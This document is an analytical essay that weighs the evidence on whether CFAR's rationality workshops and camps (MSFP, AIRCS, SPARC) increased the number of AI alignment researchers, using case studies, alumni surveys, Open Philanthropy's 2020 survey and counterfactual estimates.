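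Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a graduate student in logic at UC Berkeley, was already interested in AI safety when he attended the 2015 MSFP, but he assumed he needed several more years of education before he could contribute. The program persuaded him that he didn't have to wait for permission. He became a research associate at MIRI, where he helped with Garrabrant's research and with preparing papers. CFAR reported no estimate of how long he would otherwise have waited, but his assumption suggests it would have been years.

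Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen both attended the same three-week program, and its record has some outside support. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes a grant page on which Open Philanthropy expressed doubts about CFAR's management and saw only limited improvement over two years. It made a possible exception for the 2015 MSFP, which it understood to have been "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI". Open Philanthropy had no obvious reason to flatter CFAR, although its information may well have come from MIRI or CFAR.

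### Better researchers, not only more of them

In line with its 2016 change of focus, CFAR also wanted credit for improving people already in the field. Soares estimated that 5 to 10 percent of MIRI's research output came from CFAR making MIRI's staff more effective. On a team of six, that would be about the same as adding one researcher who worked between a third and a little over half of the time.

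Taylor estimated that CFAR, including its alumni events and network, had made her 15 to 20 percent more productive. When she got stuck on a research question, she used a technique called focusing, which means paying attention to a vague feeling until one can put it into words. She asked herself why she thought the thing was possible at all, and the answer often helped her continue. Garrabrant said he spent more time thinking about how he did research and had formed long collaborations with people he would not otherwise have approached.

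These benefits are plausible, but nobody measured them, and it is hard to say what 15 percent more research on the foundations of reasoning would look like. During *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), an online question-and-answer session, a CFAR staff member said the organization was "in the business of helping create scientists" more than doing science. In another comment, staff said that a good number of AI safety researchers gave CFAR some credit for their habits of thought. In its progress report that month, CFAR guessed that effects other than career changes made up about half of its total impact. If so, a count of recruits leaves out about half of what CFAR achieved, but CFAR had few ways to check the guess.

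### The Boston house and the Future of Life Institute

MIRI existed before the workshops, but CFAR could argue that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) might not have existed without CFAR. FLI works to reduce threats to humanity's survival, particularly from AI. Its founders in March 2014 were Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Victoria Krakovna, a doctoral student in Boston. All but Aguirre had attended a CFAR workshop or one of the camps that led to CFAR.

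In CFAR's account, the story began with Krakovna, who before 2011 mostly read about rationality online and hadn't thought much about AI safety. She went to one of the early camps in the summer of 2011, then moved to Boston that fall for her PhD and looked up some Bostonians she had met at the camp. Boston's LessWrong group had met monthly since at least 2010, but it became much more active between 2011 and 2013 as members came back from workshops with ideas and friends from California. Conversations in the group helped persuade Krakovna to take the risk from AI more seriously.

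In 2013 Krakovna, Jim Babcock and several others moved into a shared house they called Citadel. They modeled it on houses they had seen in California and New York. Residents practiced rationality techniques, put up visitors and talked about which of the world's problems mattered most.

Tallinn, Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark came to CFAR by another route. Tallinn and Tegmark had worked with Aguirre on a 2011 Foundational Questions Institute conference, and by 2013 they and Chita-Tegmark wanted to do more about existential risk. Tallinn and the Tegmarks attended CFAR's March 2013 workshop. That fall they got to know the Boston group, and Krakovna met Tallinn and Tegmark when they visited Citadel. The founders now had money, contacts and a house full of people willing to work without pay.

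In 2014, volunteers did much of the work of setting up FLI and planning its first big conference. Krakovna was in charge of them, and they used Citadel as a base. Some came from the Boston group, and others from universities and effective altruism groups. Members of the wider community, some of whom knew each other through CFAR, helped with tasks such as designing the website.

The conference took place in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and brought leading AI researchers from universities and companies together with people who worked on safety. It led Elon Musk to donate $10 million for AI safety research. FLI distributed the money, and Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million. The conference also led to an open letter on research priorities, which more than 8,000 people had signed by early 2017, including Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google. Krakovna met the leaders of the AI company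 DeepMind there, which eventually led to a job on its safety team. Of the people in the case studies, she comes closest to being a forum reader whom the workshops turned into an AI safety researcher.

Tegmark, who was not on CFAR's staff, wrote that CFAR was "instrumental in the birth of the Future of Life Institute" because meeting so many talented and idealistic people gave him confidence that the founders could succeed. Babcock guessed that without CFAR, Citadel would not have existed in 2013 and the Boston group would have been much less able to help.

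Krakovna's own guess was a little different. She thought that without inspiration and support from the rationality community, FLI probably would not have been founded in the same form, and there might have been no conference in January 2015. Some of the founders would most likely have started another project on existential risk. But her guess was about the community as a whole, including Boston meetups that predated CFAR. Ben Hoffman, another alumnus in the case studies, tried to separate CFAR's influence from the community's when explaining his own move into existential risk work. He credited CFAR directly with about 20 percent of the changes in his thinking, and the wider community, which CFAR had also influenced, with another 40 percent. Krakovna gave no such split, so CFAR's part in founding FLI could have been anything from modest to decisive.

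In July 2015, FLI recommended a $111,757 grant to CFAR for a workshop for 45 promising AI students, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. The grant was not improper, but FLI's founders and CFAR were clearly on good terms when CFAR collected the founders' recollections.

### Arbital and the donors who changed jobs

CFAR's second example was Arbital, a website meant to make complicated subjects such as existential risk easier to discuss. Yudkowsky had the idea in 2014. Alexei Andreev began building the site in 2015, and by the spring of 2016 he had a team of four, all CFAR alumni. Andreev said he needed people with strong technical skills who shared the project's aims, and that they were hard to find. He had met his co-founder, Eric Rogstad, at CFAR's 2014 alumni reunion. Eric Bruylant first heard about Arbital from Andreev while in the Bay Area for the 2015 MSFP.

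Andreev was a game designer when he attended one of the 2011 camps. Afterwards he took a job at Google and donated mainly to MIRI, then left for startups, and then started Arbital. He thought each step could have happened without CFAR, but might also have come later or not at all. A few small delays could have added up, because he would have been much less likely to start Arbital if he hadn't already decided to do a startup.

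Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar, the fourth member of the team, described a sharper change. Rogstad, who attended a workshop in June 2014, thought that without it he would have had an ordinary software job and given away a tenth of his income. Zolayvar was a Google engineer in Seattle who donated mostly to global poverty charities. She expected that she would still have been doing something similar, unless another event, such as an effective altruism conference, had changed her plans. Both had met people at CFAR who worked directly on the problems they cared about, and had begun to think they could do the same.

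Garrabrant and Taylor, by contrast, had been considering work related to AI safety before their workshops, and thought they would probably have ended up at MIRI anyway. In these few cases, CFAR made a bigger difference to the software engineers than to the researchers. The value of that difference was still unclear when CFAR published its case studies, because Arbital had barely begun. CFAR could claim only that Arbital had the potential to affect public discussion.

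Alumni who went into effective altruism organizations told similar stories. Peter McIntyre was a medical student in Australia when he attended a workshop in January 2015. Meeting conference organizers there led him to run a conference in Melbourne, and the contacts he made led to a job at 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. He thought he would otherwise probably have finished medical school, and perhaps joined such an organization two years later. Stefan Schubert, a researcher at the Centre for Effective Altruism, guessed that without the workshop he would have followed much the same path one or two years later, or stayed in a more traditional academic job.

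CFAR chose these people because they were doing work it valued. It thanked them for agreeing to appear, so anyone who refused is missing. The case studies can show how a workshop might change a career, but not how often this happened.

### Counting the alumni

CFAR tried to answer the second question by surveying all its alumni in May 2016 and again, with a longer survey, in June 2017. It published the results that December (CFAR 2017). Staff read each reply and counted a person only if they judged that the person was now on a high-impact path, that this path was substantially better than the old one, and that CFAR had played a significant role in the change. Of 894 alumni, 159 met all three criteria, or about 18 percent.

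| Main kind of work | Alumni counted |
|---|---|
| Giving money | 32 |
| On the way to a technical AI safety career, without a job or track record yet | 28 |
| Effective altruist work or plans, outside technical AI safety and mostly outside the movement's organizations | 27 |
| Jobs at effective altruism or AI organizations, other than MIRI and CFAR | 19 |
| Leading or helping local groups and events | 17 |
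| Working at or with MIRI | 15 |
| Working with CFAR, SPARC or ESPR | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

Donors met CFAR's minimum if they had given at least $5,000 to effective charities or planned to give 5 percent of their income. To meet the test for CFAR's own role, a donor had to have given $5,000 more than staff would have expected without CFAR. CFAR published no such threshold for careers, and staff used their judgment.

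The total could easily be too low. About half the alumni never answered, and CFAR counted about a quarter of those who did as having no increase in impact because they had written too little. But CFAR also counted some people for work it expected them to do in the future, including the 28 who did not yet have a job in AI safety.

CFAR also tried to estimate how effective its mainline workshops were compared with special programs on AI, such as MSFP. It scored each person's increase in impact from 0.1 to 10. Because many people had attended several programs, CFAR calculated the comparison in two ways. The AI programs came out 3.7 times as effective per participant when every program got full credit for everyone who had attended it, and 2.9 times as effective when all the credit went to the first program each person attended. The average of the two is 3.3, though the AI programs also selected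 their participants differently. This result helps explain why CFAR put so much effort into AI programs over the next two years.

In July 2017 CFAR asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for interviews, and completed profiles of 22. Two either didn't reply or didn't want a profile, and CFAR left out five others because the organization seemed to have had little effect on their paths. Interviewers asked each person what "counterfactual you" would be doing in a world without CFAR. This was a clever question because it set two biases against each other. People who want to be polite to CFAR will usually say that it changed their lives, but people who want to look good will say that they would have done something valuable anyway. Staff concluded that 13 of the 22 had increased their expected impact by at least as much as a new hire at an effective altruism organization would add.

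CFAR kept the profiles private because they contained personal details, so outsiders couldn't check this conclusion. It acknowledged another weakness, that interviews with successful alumni would tend to miss anyone CFAR had drawn away from more valuable work.

The best-known figures come from CFAR's December 2019 progress report, in which CFAR counted the technical alignment researchers at MIRI, UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the alignment teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these 66 people, 38 had attended some kind of workshop, and workshops seemed to have played a "non-trivial causal role" in the careers of at least 15. CFAR acknowledged that others did such research elsewhere, but thought these five organizations made a natural group.

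Those 15 are the organizers' strongest evidence, because if even a few of them would otherwise have done something else, a handful of small residential programs noticeably enlarged a very small field. The figure of 38 is much weaker evidence. The report doesn't state that these people attended before they got their jobs, and some may not have. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists a CFAR workshop in November 2017 for people who were already researchers at MIRI, and CFAR also held one at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2018 or 2019. Attendance at events like these shows that CFAR was well connected in the field, but it doesn't show how the researchers got into it.

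According to the same report, twelve graduates of AIRCS, the workshops for programmers, had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research. As far as CFAR could tell, AIRCS had played a non-trivial part in nine of these moves. MIRI had hired six graduates, and others had gone to organizations including the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI's alignment team and Ought, a nonprofit working on AI alignment. Three of the twelve had since left their positions, two of which were internships, and were not working as alignment researchers.

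AIRCS ran about nine workshops a year with fifteen guests each, so it had offered around 270 places by then. That is one job or internship for every twenty-odd places, and fewer if one counts only the nine. The rate per person was somewhat higher, since some guests came more than once. CFAR also expected more graduates to find such work later, because earlier programs had often taken a couple of years to show results.

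Four months earlier, CFAR had given lower figures. Its *August Newsletter* (2019) counted eight AIRCS alumni in new full-time jobs in AI safety, "roughly half" of whom said the workshops had played a substantial role. The share that CFAR could take some credit for then rose to three quarters by December. New hires may explain some of the increase, but the December count also included internships, relied on CFAR's judgment instead of the alumni's own statements, and set a lower bar ("non-trivial" instead of "substantial").

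It is hard to tell how much lower, because CFAR did not define the term. In a footnote, it promised more details soon in a document called "2019 Impact Data". On 30 December, in *CFAR's 2019 Fundraiser*, CFAR's executive director, Telleen-Lawton (2019), told readers to expect posts about metrics from Dan Keys, who worked on CFAR's data. CFAR does not seem to have published the document or the posts. Neither appears in the *Timeline*, which continues until October 2020 and includes the 2017 impact report. By June 2020 the staff were on sabbatical.

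The closest thing to a definition is therefore the phrase "significant role" in the 2017 survey, which also had no fixed threshold for careers. Either phrase could cover both Tom's two-year head start and Priya's change of career. CFAR's staff decided which careers to include among the 15 and never published the list. Evidence from later programs doesn't settle the question for the workshops, because *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found no study of how many fellows would have entered the field anyway.

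## The objection that most participants were coming anyway

The organizers tried to admit people who were likely to do alignment research, so a skeptic can accept all of CFAR's counts and still doubt that the workshops achieved much. Someone who has read the Sequences, worked through a logic textbook and applied to spend a week on MIRI's open problems is already likely to be working on alignment a few years later, and might be just as likely to do so without attending the workshop.

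People selected themselves by applying, and the organizers then chose among them, accepting roughly one in five applicants for the first minicamp. The better organizers are at spotting future researchers, the more of their alumni will become researchers, even if the workshop changes nothing.

Suppose that 100 forum readers are determined to work on alignment. Sixty go to a workshop, because it's free and their friends will be there, and forty stay at home. Over the next few years, 40 percent of each group find research jobs, which makes 24 people who attended and 16 who didn't. In a survey of those 40 researchers, 60 percent would say they had been to a workshop, even though it had helped nobody. CFAR's actual figure was 38 of 66 researchers, or 58 percent. The real workshops may have helped many of those 38, but we can't tell from the percentage, because useless workshops could have produced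 it too.

The objection fits the MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) better than CFAR's mainline workshop. MSFP was for people who already wanted to do alignment research. Nate Soares, similarly, had studied for nearly 500 hours before his first MIRI workshop. CFAR's mainline workshop drew a more mixed crowd. In CFAR's December 2019 question-and-answer session, Ben Pace, who had been to a number of its events, worried that at least a quarter of the people there probably hadn't read the Sequences. A staff member replied that this had been true of many guests since the first paid workshops in 2013, and quoted an old fundraising post that listed a local politician, a police officer and a Spanish teacher among the satisfied guests. These guests were unlikely to have been heading to MIRI already, but nothing suggests that they went there after the workshop.

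So the strength of the objection depends largely on how many participants cared about AI risk but would never have acted on it without a workshop. CFAR thought there were a good many. In its progress report that month, it mentioned "many participants" who said that the workshop had somehow made them comfortable with seriously considering alignment work. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had assumed he needed several more years of education, sounds like one of them. He was already committed, as a skeptic would point out, but he wasn't yet doing the work.

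### Putting numbers on the net effect

The number of researchers a workshop adds to the field can be written as a sum over everyone who attended:

net researchers = Σ [P(joins if attending) − P(joins if not attending)]

The first term is the chance that a participant goes into alignment research after attending the workshop, and the second is the chance that they do so without attending. Priya, the invented topologist who would never have left topology without the workshop, contributes 1 − 0 = 1. Tom, the invented programmer who was going to apply in two years anyway, contributes 1 − 1 = 0. A Spanish teacher who attends and then goes back to teaching Spanish contributes 0 − 0 = 0.

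A workshop can make some participants less likely to enter the field. For example, a student might arrive with a 30 percent chance of entering it, find the group exercises unbearable, and leave with a 10 percent chance. This lowers the expected number of researchers by 0.2, but he won't appear in any list of successful alumni.

CFAR's best evidence was its count of at least 15 alignment researchers whose careers owed something to a workshop. All 15 joined the field, so their probability of joining with a workshop is 1, and only their probability of joining without one is unknown. The difference between the two might be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6 on average. These values are assumptions, since nobody has measured them. The lowest matches the bottom of the range Jessica Taylor gave for her own case, and the highest is a little above the one half implied by Patrick LaVictoire's estimate.

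Counting Tom's contribution as 0 leaves out his head start, so it helps to also count person-years over the ten years after each workshop. This count assumes that someone who would otherwise never have joined adds all ten years, and that everyone else started one year sooner and adds one. If the average difference is s, the total is 15 × [10s + (1 − s)].

| Assumed difference per person | Extra researchers | Years from extra researchers | Years from earlier starts | Total person-years |
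|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 15 | 13.5 | 28.5 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 45 | 10.5 | 55.5 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 90 | 6 | 96 |

Crediting CFAR with all 15 careers would give 150 person-years. Even on the most generous of these assumptions, more than a third of that work would have happened anyway. On the least generous, earlier starts make up nearly half of the total credited to CFAR. So even if almost everyone was coming anyway, how much sooner they came matters a good deal. Scott Garrabrant guessed that he came half a year sooner, and using that estimate would halve the figures for earlier starts.

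Nine extra researchers would have been a big addition. Without them, the five organizations would have employed 57 people instead of 66, assuming they hired nobody else in their place. One or two extra researchers would have been hard to notice, unless one was as exceptional as Garrabrant.

These sums cover only the 15, so they leave out researchers at other organizations, people who became better at work they were already doing, and anyone a workshop put off. The first two omissions make the estimate too low, and the last makes it too high.

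### Workshops that were also a hiring stage

AIRCS, the series for programmers, seems more likely to have drawn people who weren't already coming, because it recruited beyond the forum. CFAR gave AIRCS some credit for three quarters of its graduates' jobs and internships, but credited workshops in general for only about two fifths of the 38 established researchers who had attended one. This comparison somewhat favors AIRCS, because some of the 38 may already have had their jobs when they attended.

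If the average difference was 0.3 for the nine AIRCS graduates in CFAR's count, again an assumption, AIRCS added 2.7 researchers, or about one for every hundred of its roughly 250 to 270 places. If a third of the places went to people who had been before, about 175 different people attended, and AIRCS added one researcher for roughly every 65 of them. Counting in person-years would lower the estimate a little, because a summer internship adds about a quarter of a year.

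A program can also play a causal role in a hire that would have happened without it. At most companies, the final interview plays a causal role in every hire, since a candidate who doesn't turn up won't get the job. But a company that dropped final interviews would still hire many of the same people. AIRCS was partly that kind of interview for MIRI, which hired half of the graduates in CFAR's count.

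Arthur Milchior was already in MIRI's hiring process when he attended AIRCS. If MIRI had hired him, CFAR could reasonably have said that AIRCS played a non-trivial part, but without AIRCS, MIRI would presumably have decided some other way. If a programmer had never thought of applying until AIRCS, the hire could be almost entirely due to the workshop. CFAR gave no breakdown of the nine, so it is hard to say which kind was more common.

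### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

CFAR supplied all of these counts itself. A second source is a survey that Open Philanthropy, which funded CFAR, ran between September and November 2020. It covered people who were doing or considering "longtermist priority work", meaning work intended to protect humanity's long-term future. Many worked on AI, and others on preventing pandemics or building the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, offered each $200 or a donation of that amount, and received 217 replies. The survey was meant to take two hours, but many people needed longer.

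Advisers in each field suggested inviting people whose careers they thought would do an unusual amount of good. As a rough test, an adviser should have been willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to keep the person from being permanently shut out of the field. Some advisers worked at organizations the survey asked about, which Open Philanthropy acknowledged as a possible source of bias. Leaders of MIRI and CFAR were also among those who commented on the questions.

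Open Philanthropy wanted to survey people who had come to its attention since mid-2017, but respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015 on average. Eli Rose estimated in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most of the reported influences dated from 2015 to 2018. The survey would therefore have missed much of the effect of the 2011 camps and MIRI's 2013 workshops, and it probably came too early to show all the effects of AIRCS.

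Rose and a colleague, Claire Zabel, listed 34 "influences": organizations, written works, and places for discussion such as forums and local groups. They measured influence in four ways.

1. **Top factors.** Before seeing the list, respondents thought back over their lives since their early teens. They chose the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with siblings or classmates from a similar starting point. They could write anything, so a supportive family competed with CFAR. Each item's score was its share of all 867 answers.
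2. **Mentions.** This was the share of respondents who brought an item up anywhere in those open answers, however briefly.
3. **Impact points.** Respondents rated each of the 34 influences. "Slightly helped" earned 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped me a lot" 10, with the same numbers subtracted for hindering. Respondents could use each of the two extreme ratings at most three times. If someone ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped", the item received the average, (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1.
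4. **Top influences.** Respondents picked the three items on the list that had helped them most.

Each measure also had a weighted version. Open Philanthropy and its advisers weighted each respondent by their estimate of the expected value of that person's career, so one person with a weight of 50 counted as much as two with 25. Open Philanthropy preferred the weighted versions and recommended treating the four measures as about equally important.

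CFAR came fourth on the unweighted version of the first measure, though fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents named it. Answers varied so much that a few mentions were enough for a high place. The Centre for Effective Altruism and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which came third and fifth, also had fewer than 16 each, so inviting a few different people could have changed the order.

Open Philanthropy's combined measures put CFAR in a second tier with OpenAI and LessWrong. Items in this tier scored near the top on some measures and much lower on others. The first tier consisted of 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Future of Humanity Institute, local and university effective altruism groups, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Peter Singer and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's place in the first tier gives the objection some support. If his essays did more than CFAR to lead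 people into this work, some CFAR participants had probably decided to pursue it before they attended.

CFAR's score also understates the workshops' combined effect. When someone named AIRCS or MSFP, Open Philanthropy usually split the credit equally between CFAR and MIRI, as Anna Salamon had recommended. It didn't give the programs a combined score or adjust for size or cost, so it compared a workshop for 25 people directly with a famous book.

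CFAR's strong result on an open question counts somewhat in its favor, because the people who named it among their top factors had thought of it without seeing it on a list, although they did know who was asking. People who see an organization's name on a list may remember that they like it and rate it higher. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second on the measures that used the list, but only thirteenth or fifteenth on the others. Rose also looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth had contradicted themselves. They had named one item on the list as a top factor in their lives, then chosen a different one when asked to pick from the list.

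Open Philanthropy also classed ten of the survey's 34 influences as rationalist, meaning they belonged to the community around LessWrong and CFAR. Respondents felt negatively about these more often than about the others, and more often said they had been a hindrance. Some rationalist items still did well, and negative ratings were rare overall. Open Philanthropy did not publish these negative ratings for CFAR specifically.

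These are the negative terms in the formula, and the survey was poorly suited to finding them. Rose described the data as "primarily" about success stories. Someone who attended a workshop and then went back to physics would not have received an invitation, whether they loved the workshop or disliked it. Without data on these people, we can't work out how much attending changed a person's chances.

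The four measures don't separate Priya from Tom either. Respondents listed their influences under instructions not to worry about what would otherwise have happened. The survey asked about that later, but none of the measures uses those answers. Tom could honestly name his workshop as one of the four most important things in his life, because it did get him into the field. The survey therefore makes it hard to believe that CFAR mattered to nobody, but it is compatible with any of the three assumed differences.

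### What changed in a year

The obvious way to measure a workshop's effect is to compare participants with similar people who didn't go. CFAR tried this in 2012 by randomly deciding whether to admit some applicants, then surveying both groups before the workshops and again about a year later. The participants gained more in emotional stability and in general self-efficacy, the belief that you can solve the problems you face. But the sample was small and CFAR measured many outcomes, so a few were likely to look significant by chance. CFAR did not publish the full results at the time. When a member of the control group complained about this years later, Dan Keys of CFAR agreed that it had been a mistake.

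A trial measuring the workshops' effect on careers would have needed far more people. Suppose that 5 percent of applicants would become alignment researchers without a workshop and 10 percent with one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting even this doubling at the usual level of statistical significance, CFAR would have needed about 430 people in each group. The attendees would have filled 17 mainline workshops, and CFAR would have had to turn away the other group and then follow them for years.

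CFAR's larger study had no control group. Keys explained in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and keep them away for a year. Instead, he compared participants' answers before and after a workshop. Between February 2014 and April 2015, 196 people filled in a survey about a week before a four-day workshop, and 135 of them (69 percent) completed it again about a year later. Their average age at the start was just under 27.

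Keys reported each change as an effect size, d, which is the change in average score divided by the spread (standard deviation) of scores before the workshop. A person in the middle of the original group who improved by a d of 0.3 would rise to about the 62nd percentile of that group.

| Area | Significant improvement (d) | No significant change (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Happiness 0.19; life satisfaction 0.17; satisfaction with work 0.36; with romantic life 0.15; feeling less stuck 0.31 | Satisfaction with social life 0.11; social support 0.11 |
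| Personality | Self-efficacy 0.16; emotional stability 0.13; conscientiousness 0.24; extraversion 0.12 | Belief that one can change 0.07; openness 0.01; agreeableness 0.09; less perfectionism −0.07 |
| Behavior | Finding useful techniques 0.34; emotions helping more than hindering 0.41 | Useful conversations 0.02; a logic puzzle 0.19 |
| Productivity | Motivation at work 0.24; effective approaches to projects 0.45 | Hours worked −0.10; efficiency 0.21; income 0.05 |

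The two largest gains are the least trustworthy. CFAR taught participants to plan for obstacles and to treat their emotions as useful, and a year later they said they did. Keys pointed out that the workshop may have changed which answer they considered good. The more concrete measures showed little change. Income and hours worked stayed about the same. Participants reported finding a useful new technique every 59 days instead of every 98, but they had no more conversations about how to be more effective.

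The study tested reasoning directly with only a few questions. In one, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because either Anne is married and looking at George, or she is unmarried and Jack is looking at her. Half the group answered this question before the workshop, and 34 percent got it right. The other half answered it afterwards, and 43 percent got it right. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance. The tests for three other biases didn't detect them even before the workshop, so they couldn't measure whether the biases had shrunk.

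Because there was no control group, Keys looked for other explanations for the improvement. People who had benefited might have been more willing to answer the second survey. For the last two workshops, CFAR followed up with people who hadn't replied until the response rate reached 88 percent, and the average improvement was the same as in the whole sample. Participants might also have become happier and more organized just by getting older. But the time between surveys ranged from about six to eighteen months, and people who had waited longer had not improved more.

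That check guards against slow, steady growth better than against a quick rebound. People may sign up when they feel stuck, and most people who feel stuck feel less so after a few months, even without a workshop. Keys asked five colleagues whether participants tended to arrive at a low point or a high point, on a scale from −10 to 10. The average answer was 0.4, and all five stressed how unsure they were. Many participants had also signed up months ahead, which gave them time to recover before the first survey. A rebound could still explain some of the improvement, especially in how stuck people felt.

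Keys did not set out to measure participants' effect on the world, and none of the reported outcomes was a change of career. This is the main problem with using the results to answer the skeptic's question. A participant who became happier with work may have left Google for MIRI, or may have stayed at Google and liked it more.

### A course that asked about plans first

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, later came closer to measuring whether participants would have entered the field anyway, and did so at little expense. In 2022 it offered 342 people places on a course of readings and group discussions about alignment. The application form asked about their experience and career plans. BlueDot later searched for the alumni online and sent them a survey in January 2024.

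It found 123 of them working roughly full-time on AI safety, or a little over a third. Eighteen had already been doing this when BlueDot accepted them, which leaves 105. Of these, 85 had written on their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had some idea of how to get there. Only 20 had expressed no such interest. BlueDot thought that without the course most of the 20 would not be in the field, and that the course had helped the other 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them.

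A simple count of alumni in the field would have given BlueDot 123 successes, about six times the 20 it credited to a change of direction. Even 20 may be slightly too high, because BlueDot's evidence was that "most" of them would otherwise be doing something else, but it counted them all. Some would surely have heard about AI safety anyway after ChatGPT came out that November. But a person who writes "I hope to work on AI safety" on a form doesn't always do it, so the course may have made the difference for a few of the 85.

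These figures are better than CFAR's because BlueDot had people's plans in writing before the course could affect them or their memories. CFAR asked its most successful alumni, years later, to imagine what they would have done if they had never come.

BlueDot's figures also give a rough check on the assumptions about CFAR. Twenty of 105 is 19 percent. If the same share of the 38 researchers who had been to workshops owed their careers to them, the workshops produced about seven extra researchers, which is between the middle and highest estimates above. This assumes that all 38 attended before they were hired. Some probably did not, which would lower the figure. The programs also differed. A week in a house with MIRI's researchers influences people more than a reading group does, and in 2013 there were fewer other ways into the field, but MIRI's guests were probably more committed to begin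 with than BlueDot's students.

### What a head start is worth

If the workshops mostly brought people into the field sooner, a defender can reply that delays do more harm in a small field, where each person counts for more and early arrivals such as Benya Fallenstein bring in others.

Suppose the field grows by a quarter every year, and the value of a year of someone's work is its share of all the field's work that year. If a year of work in 2015 counts as 1, a year in 2016 counts as 0.8, a year in 2017 as 0.64, and so on. Priya's ten years, from 2015 to 2024, add up to about 4.5. Tom's two extra years, 2015 and 2016, add up to 1.8. His head start is then worth 40 percent of her whole change of career, compared with 20 percent if we simply count years. The growth rate is invented, but in any field that grows quickly, a head start is worth more by this measure than by a simple count of years.

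The reply is weaker if starting early means starting less prepared. Tom lost only some money, but a student who leaves a PhD two years early gives up two years of supervised research and may be a worse researcher for a long time. The reply also assumes that the post would otherwise have stayed empty, as Soares believed it would have at MIRI. At an organization with a good runner-up, Tom's early arrival would mostly have kept someone else from getting the job.

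We can still only guess whether a head start was most of the effect or only part of it, as CFAR's doubts about judging counterfactuals suggest. In December 2019, a few months before the workshops stopped, CFAR hoped to hire someone to help Keys gather and analyze more data, and it was setting up an outside advisory board to publish reports on its progress.

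## SPARC and the recruitment of gifted teenagers

The objection that participants would have entered the field anyway is weaker for SPARC's high school students, few of whom had settled on a career. If two weeks at the camp led one of them into alignment research, the camp might have added a whole career rather than just starting one earlier. But it could take ten years to find out, because the student still had to finish school, a degree and perhaps a doctorate.

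### Why the founders wanted students so young

Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang started SPARC in 2012. Davey interviewed Zhang, the camp's director, for the Future of Life Institute and described the founders' reasoning in *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (2018). They thought that some of the best high school students might go on to make important breakthroughs in AI, and that AI would be safer if the people who built it were thoughtful and broad-minded.

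This aim is broader than recruiting alignment researchers. A student who went on to build AI at a large company could still count as a success if the camp had made them more careful.

The organizers were more specific about careers when they asked FLI for money in 2015. They proposed a summer program for "extraordinarily gifted high school students", such as competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It would emphasize AI, correcting one's own biases, and choosing a career that does a lot of good, "including AI safety research as a primary consideration". Two classes would cover AI's effects on society. FLI published this summary in its list of recommended grants, and it also appears in *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC*, Open Philanthropy's explanation of its own 2016 grant.

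Open Philanthropy also said openly that it hoped a stronger camp would interest some of the most mathematically talented young Americans in effective altruism, "and therefore in causes we are likely to support". It admitted that it could not easily assess the camp's impact so far because the students were still in high school, so it relied on their obvious talent, its high opinion of several instructors, and conversations with people who knew the camp.

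The organizers described the camp more mildly in public. *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop* (Critch, 2013) listed three teaching objectives. Students would learn mathematical tools for thinking about large-scale decisions, such as which charities are effective, learn to notice common biases, for example in choosing a career, and practice the social and work habits they needed to join "teams that will work on important problems". *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Ford, 2014) introduced Christiano as the camp's program manager and said the hope was to encourage students to "reflect thoughtfully on their own effect on the world".

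These descriptions do not contradict the public proposal to FLI. But a parent who read only the descriptions would probably not have guessed that the organizers wanted students to consider AI safety research in particular.

### What happened at the camp

The organizers could find gifted teenagers through the rankings of annual mathematics contests. Critch described SPARC as a camp for students with top national rankings, and Davey wrote in 2018 that most of the students had won mathematics or computing olympiads. Zhang reasoned that such students seldom needed more mathematics and would gain more from learning to get on with people and argue productively, as the instructors themselves would have at that age. He taught classes on social skills and sometimes led improvisation games. The staff also tried admitting a few excellent writers, who Zhang thought brought something the olympiad students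 lacked.

Evan Chen, now known for coaching olympiad students, attended SPARC in 2013 and 2014 and returned as a counselor in 2015. In *Things SPARC*, he recalled technical classes on subjects such as Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. He also described a class on posture and one on "aversion factoring", which means working out why you avoid something, such as exercise, and fixing the cause. He learned to climb trees in a class on expanding one's comfort zone.

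AI took up a fair part of the program by 2016. Over that summer and the next, the camp held more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and threats to humanity's survival. Steinhardt taught machine learning and TensorFlow, Google's software for it. Christiano taught "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, taught a class on optimization. Guest speakers came from OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, Dropbox and Quora.

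In 2017, at an alumnus's suggestion, the staff made half of the classes optional, and students still filled them. The founders thought conversations after class often mattered more than the classes, so they set aside time for group discussions and one-on-one talks.

SPARC cost about $90,000 in 2015, or roughly $3,000 a student if thirty attended. The low cost depended on unpaid staff. Christiano and Steinhardt were doctoral students at Berkeley and Stanford, Critch was a research fellow at MIRI, and Zhang taught mathematics at Berkeley. Only Salamon drew a salary, and her main job was running CFAR. Steinhardt also had to find corporate donors.

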